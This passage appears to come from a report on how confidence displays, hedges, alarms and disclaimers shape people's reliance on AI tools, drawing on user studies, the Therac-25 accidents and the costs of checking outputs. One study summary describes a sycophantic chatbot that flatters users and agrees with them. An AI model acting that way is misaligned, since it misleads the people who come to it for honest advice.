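When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. That is reasonable for judging the answer, since a confidence score adds nothing once the truth is known, but less so for judging the tool. A tool that labels its mistakes "low confidence" is more useful than one that labels them "high confidence". Participants did react to this somewhat, losing slightly more trust when they had seen a high-confidence indicator.

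The small effects may also reflect the setting. Each person saw one example from an unfamiliar chatbot and had nothing to compare the indicator with. They had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show how many wrong answers they would have acted on.

### Uncertainty by word, by argument or for the whole answer

A single score for a long answer gives no clue about which part is doubtful. More detail should help people find the weak point, but an experiment with 192 American participants found no such benefit. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used eight difficult medical questions and again had the tool answer four of them wrongly. Every group saw the same answers with a different display:

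- The baseline group saw no information about uncertainty.
- The whole-answer group saw a bar with one score.
- The relation group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- The word group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and a darker shade meant more uncertainty.

| Display | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
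|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Relation | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading uncertain words darker made people agree with the tool more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% at baseline. People accepted right and wrong answers each about six points more often, so accuracy hardly changed. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about the rest of the text. If the model gives most of its words a high probability, a wrong answer will contain only a few dark patches, and the pale words around them can look as if they have been checked. A dark patch may also mark an unusual phrase rather than a doubtful fact.

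The relation diagram reduced outside checking. People clicked a link for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% at baseline, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests the checks they skipped would not have caught many errors.

People who saw the diagram may also have skipped the less useful checks. They ran searches to check 33.9% of the tool's wrong answers but only 15.7% of its right ones, while the baseline group's search rates for wrong and right answers did not differ significantly. But the better-directed searches did not lead to better final answers. One participant in the experiment reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

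The whole-answer score lowered people's confidence in their own answers. On average, people also accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones, but these differences were not statistically significant.

The experiment compares three realistic designs, but it can't isolate the effect of detail because the displays also differed in other ways. Each looked different, and the shading used token probabilities while the other two used scores that the model stated when asked. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a different result, in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

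### Hedges on the right moves and the wrong ones

To find out how much the placement of hedges matters, researchers need to keep the wording the same and vary which answers are hedged. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) did this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle game. A person who could see a target pattern described pieces to the AI model GPT-4.1, which had to pick them out from 24 similar-looking pieces. The person could not see which piece the model chose. In the recordings used, the model chose correctly about 36% of the time.

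In the experiment, 210 British participants took the person's side and judged the model's moves. They could accept a move, undo it, ask the model to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. One group saw the model's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. The other groups saw one of the following:

- the original message with a precise description of the chosen piece;
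- the description with a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which required knowing the correct piece;
- the description with a hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was high;
- the original message with a view of the board.

The last column below, calculated from the other figures, counts a decision as good if the person accepted a right move or did not accept a wrong one.

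| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 42 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56 |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54 |
| Original message and board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68 |

With only the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The description let them compare the chosen piece with the one they had asked for, and acceptance of wrong moves fell by 21 points. Adding hedges to wrong moves reduced their acceptance by another 21 points, with little drop in acceptance of right moves. People given these hedges did about as well as people who could see the board.

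Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty lost this benefit. Of the 42 moves that carried one, 29 (69%) were wrong. But about 64% of all moves were wrong, so a hedge was only about 1.25 times as likely on a wrong move as on a right one. People still took the hedges seriously, accepting 49% of the right moves that carried one, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. They accepted 62% of wrong moves without a hedge, compared with 56% for a description alone, perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance.

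Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. They have strong evidence that badly placed hedges are worse than perfectly placed ones. Their evidence that badly placed hedges are worse than no hedges is weaker, because the differences from the description-only group were not statistically significant. The harm would probably be greater with a more accurate tool. If 80% of moves were right and people reacted in the same way, good decisions would fall from about 71 per 100 with a description alone to about 58 with the model's hedges.

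Rejecting every move would have been a good decision 64% of the time. Only people who had perfect hedges or could see the board did better, so although the description was much better than the original message, it still left people too willing to accept moves from a model that was usually wrong.

Many of the model's errors came without high uncertainty, because its uncertainty rose with only some of the things that made the task hard. It rose when the instructions became vaguer, but it hardly changed when the researchers put more pieces resembling the target on the board, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. The model often became confident in one of the wrong pieces instead of dividing its confidence among the similar ones.

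The participants judged recordings, so their choices had no consequences for the game. In a live game, asking for an explanation or giving a clearer instruction would take time, and people might do it less often.

### Why hedges help in some experiments and not in others

In a 2024 experiment on medical questions, Kim and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8% in the group that saw first-person hedges. Within that group, accuracy was much the same for hedged and unhedged answers. Poelitz and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that hedges lower acceptance without improving accuracy, but this fits only the comparison within the group. A hedge can make people use a tool more carefully without helping them tell which of its answers are right.

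Results for numerical confidence scores are also mixed. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which the scores improved people's performance. Poelitz and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues in which the scores made people accept high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but did not improve their decisions.

The best-tested explanation is that hedges help when they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the puzzle experiment, changing only where the hedges appeared, with the same wording and moves, removed most of their benefit. But hedges can sometimes help without making this distinction, because random hedges raised accuracy on the medical questions. Making the distinction may also not be enough, since people must notice the hedges and know what they mean.

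Random hedges can help if people respond by checking and their checks are good enough to find mistakes. This fits the 2024 experiment. On questions the tool got wrong, people without AI answered 64.7% correctly, while those who saw the tool's plain answers got only 33.0% right, so the second group had a lot to gain by doing their own research.

The 2026 experiment on medical questions shows the limits of this explanation. Its participants also had links and a search engine, but none of the uncertainty displays improved their answers. They may have had less to gain from a reminder to check, because at baseline they reported using an internet search for about half of the answers, while people who saw plain answers in the 2024 experiment did so for 19%. The displays were also bars, diagrams and shading, which may be easier to overlook than a sentence that begins "I'm not sure". Nobody has compared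 the two kinds of signal on the same questions, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

A third explanation is that people need information the tool lacks to improve on its output. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had trouble with the same cases as the AI, so they were no better than it at the cases where it reported low confidence.

Suppose a tool answers 100 questions. It is right on 76 of the 80 it marks as confident and 12 of the 20 it marks as unsure, for a total of 88. The marks do a good job of separating the answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be. If the operator replaces the tool's unsure answers with their own and gets half of them right, the total falls to 86. If the operator gets 80% of them right, it rises to 92. The value of the same marks therefore depends on how the operator's knowledge compares with the tool's on the questions marked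 unsure.

In the puzzle, people had this kind of advantage because they knew which piece they wanted and the model didn't. A plain description of the chosen piece let them use that knowledge, and it reduced the acceptance of wrong moves as much as perfect hedges did afterwards. When a tool's own uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors, giving the operator something to compare with what they know may help more than adding hedges.

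People may also learn how reliable a tool's hedges are by using it. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence affected what people believed about an AI's answers, but the accuracy they had observed more strongly affected which answers they accepted. Participants who answered eight medical questions in one sitting had little chance to discover that the hedges were random. Someone who used the same search engine every day and found out which answers were right would probably notice, and would stop checking when a hedge appeared.

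## What happens when warnings are frequent, wrong or permanent?

People who see uninformative warnings every day learn to ignore them, including the occasional one that matters. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident on 21 March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, which had used the machine for two years without a serious accident.

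The operator, who sat outside the shielded treatment room, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron beam. She corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to keep the other settings, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem. A sheet on the side of the machine explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error. According to the display, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested. The operator pressed the P key, for "proceed", as she normally did after a pause, and the machine stopped again with the same message.

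In fact the patient had received an overdose. After the first attempt he felt heat and something like an electric shock, and he was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 rads prescribed. He died of complications five months later.

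The cause was a software bug. If an operator corrected the entry quickly, the software could set one part of the machine for the old mode and another for the new one. The radiation exceeded what the machine's dose sensors could measure, which probably explains why the display showed a large underdose instead of a large overdose.

### Why pressing the key made sense

An operator involved in one of the Therac-25 overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunction messages, which were common and mostly unrelated to patient safety. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, quotes her testimony and cites a therapist at another clinic who reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators could resume treatment with one keystroke up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

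Investigating each message for five minutes would have taken that clinic more than three hours on a day with 40 messages. Many of the messages were probably accurate, since the machine may really have been delivering a low dose rate. But an operator who wants to know whether a patient is in danger learns as little from an accurate report of a harmless fault as from a false alarm.

The same operator had been taught that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. The operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and nothing in the supplied materials indicated that they could mean danger to a patient. In Tyler, the reading of 6 units also fitted the usual harmless explanation. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that "dose input 2" meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The sheet did not say this, so the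 operator could judge the code only by her general experience of malfunction messages. That explanation would have given her a reason to check on the patient before giving him more radiation.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, could not reproduce the message, and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise, went straight in and found the patient moaning for help, but he had already received the overdose that killed him three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. He and the operator discovered that the fault appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly, as a practised operator would. Leveson and Turner count six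 known overdoses by Therac-25 machines between June 1985 and January 1987.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways people depend on a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the system gives a warning. *Reliance*, used here in a narrower sense than before, is not acting when it gives none. An operator complies with a scan monitor by re-examining a flagged image, and relies on it by leaving an unflagged image alone.

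Compliance with warnings should depend on how likely a fault is after a warning, and reliance on silence should depend on how likely a fault is without one. For the scan monitor described earlier, the chance of a fault was 27% after a warning and 0.2% after silence. If its false alarms doubled, the chance after a warning would fall to 16%, but the chance after silence would barely change. If it instead missed half of the faults it now detects, the chance after a warning would fall by about as much, as calculated earlier, but the chance after silence would rise to 1.2%.

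*Experimental Investigation of Simultaneous Use of Automation and Alert Systems* (Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues, 2014) summarises experiments by Dixon and Wickens, among others, which found that false alarms delay people's responses to true alerts (the *cry-wolf effect*). The experiments also found that after missed alerts, people rely less on the alert system and watch for failures themselves.

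Maehigashi and colleagues then tested how a monitoring system's errors affect trust in the automation it monitors. Forty students searched for letters on one screen while an automated vehicle followed a line on another. The automation stopped steering for ten seconds either four or eight times in each 12-minute trial, depending on the group, and the student had to take over. The monitoring system alerted students by flashing a red frame around the search window. Each student completed three trials with different patterns of alerts, and after each one rated their trust in the monitoring system and the automation.

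| Alerts during the trial | Trust in the alert system | Trust in the automation | Response to the last true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure, no false alarms | Higher | Higher | Faster |
| Half of the failures, no false alarms | Lower | Lower | Faster |
| Every failure, and an equal number of false alarms | Lower | Higher | Slower |

The slower response to alerts in the last row may have been reasonable. Half of those alerts were false, so it made sense to look at the vehicle before taking over. In the trial with missed failures, every alert was true, so people were right to respond quickly even though they trusted the alert system less.

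The drop in trust in the automation is harder to justify, because the automation failed equally often in all three trials. Missed alerts made those failures more serious or more noticeable, and people apparently blamed the automation as well as the monitor. False alarms did not reduce trust in the automation, although in the earlier experiment with eight gauge aids they had reduced trust in the other aids more than misses did. Those other systems were also diagnostic aids, so people may have expected them to give false alarms too. A false alarm about a vehicle that is still on its line, by contrast, shows that the automation is working.

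In the experiment above, the number of alert errors depended on how often the automation failed. Maehigashi and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 38 students, in which they kept the number of alert errors the same for people with good and bad automation. The students first used the automation without any alerts. Those who highly trusted it were slow to respond to a true alert, a result that did not appear in the earlier experiment. A reliable tool can therefore make people slower to respond to its fault signals, even when the monitor has given no false alarms.

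### Responding as often as alarms are true

Operators who can't tell true alarms from false ones may respond to about the same proportion of alarms as turn out to be true, a pattern called *probability matching*. If 27% of alarms are true, for example, they would respond to about 27% of them. This is never the best policy when all the alarms look alike, though it may feel like a sensible compromise.

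Suppose a monitor gives 100 identical alarms, of which 27 are true. Checking an alarm takes five minutes and always finds a fault if there is one. A missed fault adds either 60 or 10 minutes of work later.

| Policy | Total cost if a missed fault costs 60 minutes | Total cost if a missed fault costs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Check every alarm | 500 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Check 27 alarms at random | 1,318 minutes | 332 minutes |
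| Check none | 1,620 minutes | 270 minutes |

If p is the chance that an alarm is true, L the loss from missing a fault and c the loss from stopping to check, the operator should check every alarm when pL is greater than c, and otherwise none. If 27% of alarms are true, checking is worthwhile when L is more than about 3.7 times c. Matching, which here means checking 27% of the alarms, gives a result between those of checking all and checking none, because it applies the worse policy to some of the alarms.

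An operator can have good reasons to check only some alarms. The operator may notice that alarms are more often true after a software update, and so check only those. An operator who has stopped checking may also check an occasional alarm to find out whether the monitor has improved. And when there is no time to check every alarm, checking some is better than checking none if a missed fault could do serious harm.

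For the Therac-25, a missed overdose could be fatal, so under the formula checking is worthwhile even if very few messages indicate one. In practice, the number of messages made this difficult. A working camera and intercom would have made it much easier to find out whether the patient was in distress.

### Alarms with more than one level

A *graded alarm* indicates how likely or how serious a fault is. Suppose the monitor above labels 25 of its 100 alarms "fault likely", of which 20 are true, and the other 75 "fault possible", of which 7 are true. If each missed fault wastes 20 minutes, checking every alarm takes 500 minutes and checking none wastes 540. Checking only the "fault likely" alarms uses 265 minutes, including the 140 lost to the 7 missed faults.

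The grades don't always help. If a missed fault loses the operator 60 minutes, checking only the "likely" alarms loses 545 minutes, so the operator should still check them all. An extra level is useful only if it would lead the operator to treat some alarms differently.

Grading alarms by severity can do harm if the designers grade them badly. The Therac-25 had two levels of shutdown. A "treatment suspend" required a full reset, while a "treatment pause" required only one key to resume. Malfunction 54 caused a pause, so the screen showed the less serious level, which gave the operator another reason to continue.

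Operators also have to learn what each level means in practice. *Learning to Trust* (2026) uses a task designed to isolate this learning. An AI judges an image with dots and states its confidence, and people decide whether it is right. The dot counts are identical, so the image gives no clue, and the AI is right only half the time, so people can do better than chance only by learning how its confidence relates to its accuracy. In one version the scale is reversed, so the AI is right more often when it reports low confidence. People who learn this can use the signal as well as an ordinary one, but those who take high confidence at face value will do worse than chance.

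This kind of learning needs feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to AI advisers over repeated conversations. People adjusted to an adviser's record only when they were explicitly told the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded them just as well as one with a perfect record.

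Feedback at the Therac-25 clinics was slow and misleading. In December 1985 a machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a woman, leaving striped red marks on her hip. The staff investigated other possible causes and X-rayed her heating pad. AECL told them that no machine malfunction could have caused the damage. They also discounted a malfunction because AECL had claimed that recent modifications made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. They suspected the machine only after another overdose there about a year later. Until then, the case gave them no reason to take the machine's messages more seriously.

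### A warning beside every answer

A permanent notice such as "AI can make mistakes" is the extreme case of a frequent warning. It appears beside every answer, right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong.

A newcomer can still learn about the tool from the notice. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be right always or only 80% of the time, and so gives each answer a 90% chance of being right. If the notice convinces them that the chatbot does make mistakes, they should lower that to 80% for every answer, but reading the notice again should not change it further.

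*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that survey respondents largely knew AI could be wrong and disliked vague reminders of it. They preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy" or "verify results". The researchers recommend against repeating the general warning to experienced users, though new users may need it more often. The preferred instructions at least remind people of something they can do, but the preference doesn't show that people would check more answers after reading them.

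Experiments suggest that general notices have little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter and agree. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat. The mildest banner disclosed only basic information about the AI, and people who saw it rated the AI much like those who saw no label, with all differences below 0.08 standard deviations. With roughly 650 people in each group, an effect of around 0.15, the smallest the researchers considered important, remains possible.

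The stronger banners disclosed that the AI was sycophantic, and one also described the effects this could have. People who saw these banners rated the AI as less objective and its responses as lower in quality. But they felt just as understood and cared for as people who had not seen them, and the banners had limited effect on how susceptible they were to the AI's advice. Knowing that an adviser tends to flatter people may not help someone recognise which parts of its advice are flattery.

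*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also concludes that disclaimers are ineffective, even with technically knowledgeable people, but its evidence is much weaker. The study had only 52 participants, mostly young and highly educated, and did not measure whether they noticed the disclaimer. If they didn't, the result reflects the disclaimer's placement more than its wording.

### Notices with more information

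Zhou and colleagues tested whether more detail helps by comparing the "AI can make mistakes" notice with a set of risk cards. Each card named a risk, gave an example of a health conversation where it arose, and explained what was wrong with the response. Some participants read about general risks of language models and others about risks specific to health. Half of the card conditions also explained how the models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities. Of the 500 American participants, 384 read cards and 116 saw only the generic notice. All of them then viewed the same five health conversations and answered questions about their attitudes.

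The table gives the differences in standard deviations, with negative numbers for a decrease.

| Comparison | Trust in AI for health information | Confidence in deciding when to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, compared with the generic notice | −0.45 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Health-specific risks, compared with general risks | −0.26 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| With an explanation of how models work, compared with none | −0.21 (not significant in the main test) | −0.06 (not significant) |

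On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.13 with the generic notice and 2.73 with the cards. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the AI too much. There is some sign that they had, since people with less understanding of language models initially trusted them more, and the cards reduced their trust the most.

Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use AI, but the cards didn't. People who learn about unfamiliar risks may have good reason to feel less sure, so this isn't necessarily a failure. The effect also varied between people. With cards, participants who knew more about AI were more confident in these decisions, while those less inclined to analytical thinking were less confident. These differences come from exploratory tests and need confirmation.

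The cards made people somewhat more selective. AI became less attractive relative to ordinary web search, by about 0.3 standard deviations, both for medical questions and for help managing a condition. Its appeal didn't clearly change for lifestyle advice or emotional companionship, and people still preferred AI for companionship. But the experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether people who read the cards would accept fewer wrong answers, or whether they would also reject more right ones.

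*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured decisions by having 400 participants answer questions on logical reasoning or estimate numbers from images, then answer again after receiving a language model's advice. The advice came with one of three interventions, including a disclaimer. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, much like the indiscriminate hedge in the earlier example. In some contexts, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

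A notice could instead work as a *reliability card*, which gives the tool's record on different kinds of question. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of ordinary health questions but only 60% of questions about children's drug doses. If a tenth of the questions it gets are about doses, it is right 91.5% of the time overall. A parent who saw only that figure would be far too confident in an answer about a dose. Separate figures would give the parent a reason to check the answer, although they wouldn't show which particular dose answers are wrong.

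A test of such a card has to measure how accurately people judge the AI's predictions, as well as whether their trust falls. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes a suitable method. People without medical training get one of five introductions to an AI that classifies skin lesions. The introductions differ in how they present the AI's limitations and performance. Each person then judges the AI's classifications in 15 cases from one of five sets, so the researchers can separate the effect of the introduction from the effect of the performance people experience. Participants earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, whether that raises or lowers their trust. A card that made people equally suspicious of good and bad predictions would lower their trust but wouldn't earn them the bonus.

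## When should the operator stop, check, discount or use the output?

An operator should decide what to do with a flagged output based on both how far they believe it and how much harm a mistake would do. An 89% chance of a nodule is enough to order another scan, which takes an afternoon and causes the patient some worry, but removing part of a lung would require further tests because a mistake would do much more harm.

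### Norms for acting on a belief

Philosophers disagree about what standard a claim must meet before someone may act on it. Suppose the tool reports "nodule present" but flags a fault or low confidence, and the operator orders a follow-up scan straight away. If the patient does have a nodule, they get the right treatment, but it is less clear that the operator decided well.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp review several positions, including the *knowledge norm*, which Hawthorne and Stanley defend. It holds that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. Given the fault signal, the operator doesn't know that there is a nodule, so the operator should not have acted on the reading, even though it was true. An 89% chance arguably isn't knowledge either, so a strict version of the norm would also forbid acting on most unflagged readings. A defender can answer that the operator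 does know that a nodule is likely and may act on that. But the operator then needs a threshold for how likely is enough, and the norm doesn't include one.

Weiner's *truth norm* requires only that the claim be true. The follow-up scan meets this norm, but the norm can't guide an operator who can't tell a true flagged reading from a false one. Littlejohn's norm requires a justified belief. It would allow the operator to act on an unflagged reading that later proved wrong, but probably not on the flagged one, because being 68% sure of a nodule justifies little more than the belief that it is probable. Brown prefers a standard that varies with context and can be weaker or stronger than knowledge.

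Decision theory offers a different approach, the *expected-value norm*. The operator scores how bad each possible outcome would be, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the lowest total. The operator doesn't have to reach a set level of confidence in a claim before acting. They can follow up a nodule they only think probable, or check a "no nodule" reading they believe. Whether they chose well doesn't depend on whether the flagged reading turns out to be right, since they could not have known that. The drawback is that someone has to score all the outcomes on one scale, for example by deciding how many needless scans are as bad as one missed cancer.

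### The cost of each option

Suppose a needless follow-up costs 1, a missed nodule costs 4, and a check that settles the matter costs 0.2. Correct decisions cost nothing. These figures are invented, and a real hospital would probably count a missed cancer as far worse than four needless scans. If p is the chance of a nodule, the expected costs are:

follow up at once: 1 × (1 − p)

check first: 0.2

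take no action: 4 × p

When the tool's output is "nodule present", the instrument formula gives a 0.89 chance that there is a nodule, provided the tool is working. If the monitor has flagged a fault, the chance drops to 0.68, based on the monitor's error rates.

| Reading | Chance of a nodule | Follow up at once | Check first | Take no action | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nodule present", no flag | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 3.56 | Follow up |
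| "Nodule present", flag | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 2.72 | Check |
| "No nodule", flag | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.32 | Check |
| "No nodule", no flag | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.08 | No action |

At these costs, the operator should follow up at once when the chance of a nodule is above 80%, take no action when it is below 5%, and check when it is between the two. A flag changes what the operator should do only if it moves the chance across one of those thresholds.

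An operator therefore doesn't need a precise estimate. An operator who discards every flagged reading goes back to the initial estimate of 30%, which is poor after "nodule present" but still leads to a check. An operator who ignores the flag when the answer looks right does worse. They expected no nodule, so they accept a flagged "no nodule" with an average loss of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for a check.

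With different costs, the flag on a "nodule present" reading can stop mattering:

| Change to the costs | Without a flag | With a flag |
|---|---|---|
| A check costs 0.4 | Follow up | Follow up |
| A check costs 0.05 | Check | Check |
| A needless follow-up costs 0.5 | Follow up | Follow up |
| A needless follow-up costs 3 | Check | Check |

The flag changes the decision only when a check costs between 11% and 32% as much as a needless follow-up. If a check costs less than that, the operator should check every positive reading. If it costs more, the operator should follow up every positive reading without checking it first, including flagged ones, even though this may look careless.

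After a "no nodule" reading, the loss assigned to a missed nodule matters more. If that loss is 20 instead of 4, accepting even an unflagged "no nodule" reading gives an average loss of 0.40, so the operator should check every "no nodule" reading.

These results also depend heavily on the check being conclusive. Suppose it is right only 90% of the time, whether or not there is a nodule, and the operator acts on its result. The operator would sometimes send home a patient with a nodule, and the cost of those mistakes would cancel nearly all the savings from avoiding needless scans. The check would lower the average cost of a flagged "nodule present" by only about 0.02, which is less than the 0.2 it costs to run. It would have to be right about 96% of the time to be better than following up at once.

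### What makes a check independent

A check also has to be able to catch the particular mistake. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite the philosopher Deborah Mayo's requirement that data support a claim only if the claim would probably have done worse on the test had it been false. Running the scan tool again on the same image usually fails this requirement, because if a dark image caused a wrong reading, it will probably cause the same one again.

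A second tool can also be a poor check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a different tool also reads the flagged scan as "nodule present". If it is 95% reliable and its mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's, the chance of a nodule rises from 68% to 98%. But if the two tools learned from similar images, the second might agree with 97% of the first tool's correct readings and 60% of its wrong ones. Its agreement would then raise the chance only to 77%, below the 80% at which the operator should follow up at once.

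Users of language models often check an answer by asking again. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much this helps on Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models. They then split each error into a part that all of a model's answers to the same question shared and a part that varied from one answer to the next. The shared part accounted for a median of 0.906 of the variation in error. If ρ is that proportion, N answers are worth only this many independent ones:

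N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With ρ at 0.906, 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging answers with no shared bias would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. The part of the error that varied between answers cancelled out as expected, but it was very small. Letting the models read each other's answers over three rounds cut their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. A user who watched the answers converge would have become more confident without good reason.

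Those models were fairly small, and estimation is an unusual task, but better models also repeat their mistakes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each question in the American law school admission test. When a leading model got a question wrong, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. For GPT-5, taking the majority answer instead of the first turned a wrong answer into a right one on only 18 of 1,037 questions. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), another researcher, Ding, found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions on which more than 80% of its samples agreed.

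Asking a different company's model helps somewhat more. In the Fermi experiment, different models' errors had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models would give about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with their separate teams, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*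 (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so shared errors may persist as models improve.

Asking again is better at revealing that an answer is doubtful than at showing that it is right. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so on many of the questions that the majority got wrong, a dissenting answer could have prompted a user to consult the statute.

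Retrying makes sense when the cause of the fault is probably temporary, such as a timeout. If the cause remains, the operator needs to check the output against a source that the cause doesn't affect. If an X-ray is too dark, the operator needs a new image or a CT scan, because a second radiologist looking at the same image could make the same mistake. A legal citation needs to be checked against the court's own records. If the image is good but the nodule detector is faulty, a second radiologist can check it, provided they haven't seen the tool's mark.

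The operator also has to be able to make the check in time. The crew of the USS Vincennes had a commercial flight log that could have identified Iran Air Flight 655, but they overlooked the flight's entry, partly because they were confused about time zones. The ship's sharp turns had also thrown the documents around the room. Other instruments showed the aircraft climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending, but that information was on screens far from the ones the operators were using to follow the flight. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp conclude that the ship had suitable defeaters (reasons to doubt the output), but that they were too hard to obtain in practice.

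### When no check is possible

When there is no time for a check, or nobody to do it, the operator can *discount* the output, which means treating it as less likely to be correct, by the amount the fault signal justifies. With the original costs, following up is better than taking no action whenever the chance of a nodule is above 20%. The operator should therefore follow up a flagged "nodule present", where the chance is 68%, and accept a flagged "no nodule", where it is 8%. The operator would make the same decisions without the flags, so at these costs the flag is useful only because it can lead to a check.

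Discounting the output can still change the decision where faults are more common. In the hospital whose new scanner produced faults on 30% of scans, a patient with a flagged "no nodule" result still has a 26% chance of having a nodule, so the operator should follow up.

Operators rarely know a monitor's error rates well enough to calculate these figures. They can instead consider two extremes, that the tool is no better than chance and that the alarm is false. After "nodule present", the probability of a nodule is 30% in the first case and 89% in the second. If no check is available, the operator should follow up either way, so the size of the discount doesn't matter. After "no nodule", the probabilities are 30% and 2%, which call for different actions, so the operator has to estimate the discount at least roughly. This shortcut doesn't work for a fault that makes the tool worse than chance,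 or for one that affects only one kind of reading.

The operator can also *fall back* on a simpler method. When airspeed readings are unreliable, the procedure for airline pilots is to disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust, then set a pitch attitude and engine thrust known to give a safe speed for the aircraft's weight and altitude. Ice in the pitot probes, which are used to measure airspeed, doesn't affect either setting. The aircraft keeps flying safely while the pilots work out which airspeed indicator, if any, is right. The crew of Air France flight 447 did not carry out this procedure.

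The pilots' fallback works because it doesn't depend on the part that failed and because engineers worked out the settings in advance. It is less precise than a working airspeed indicator, but precise enough to avoid a stall. Some systems have an even simpler fallback, which is to stop. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a failed train halts before the railway takes it out of service. Stopping does some harm, but far less than a crash. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and neither can a hospital with patients waiting, so an instruction to stop using the tool has to come with an alternative.

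The alternative may also be less accurate than the flagged tool. In the chest-scan example, the tool is still right on about 83% of flagged scans, because most of the flags are false alarms. An operator who is right 70% of the time without help would do worse by ignoring the tool, and would do better to combine its output with their own reading. If the operator's reading agrees with a flagged "nodule present", the chance of a nodule rises to about 83%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to a little under half. These figures assume that the operator's mistakes are independent of the tool's. At the hospital with the new scanner, the tool is right on only about 55% of flagged scans, so the operator's unaided reading is more accurate.

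### Fixed rules and judgement

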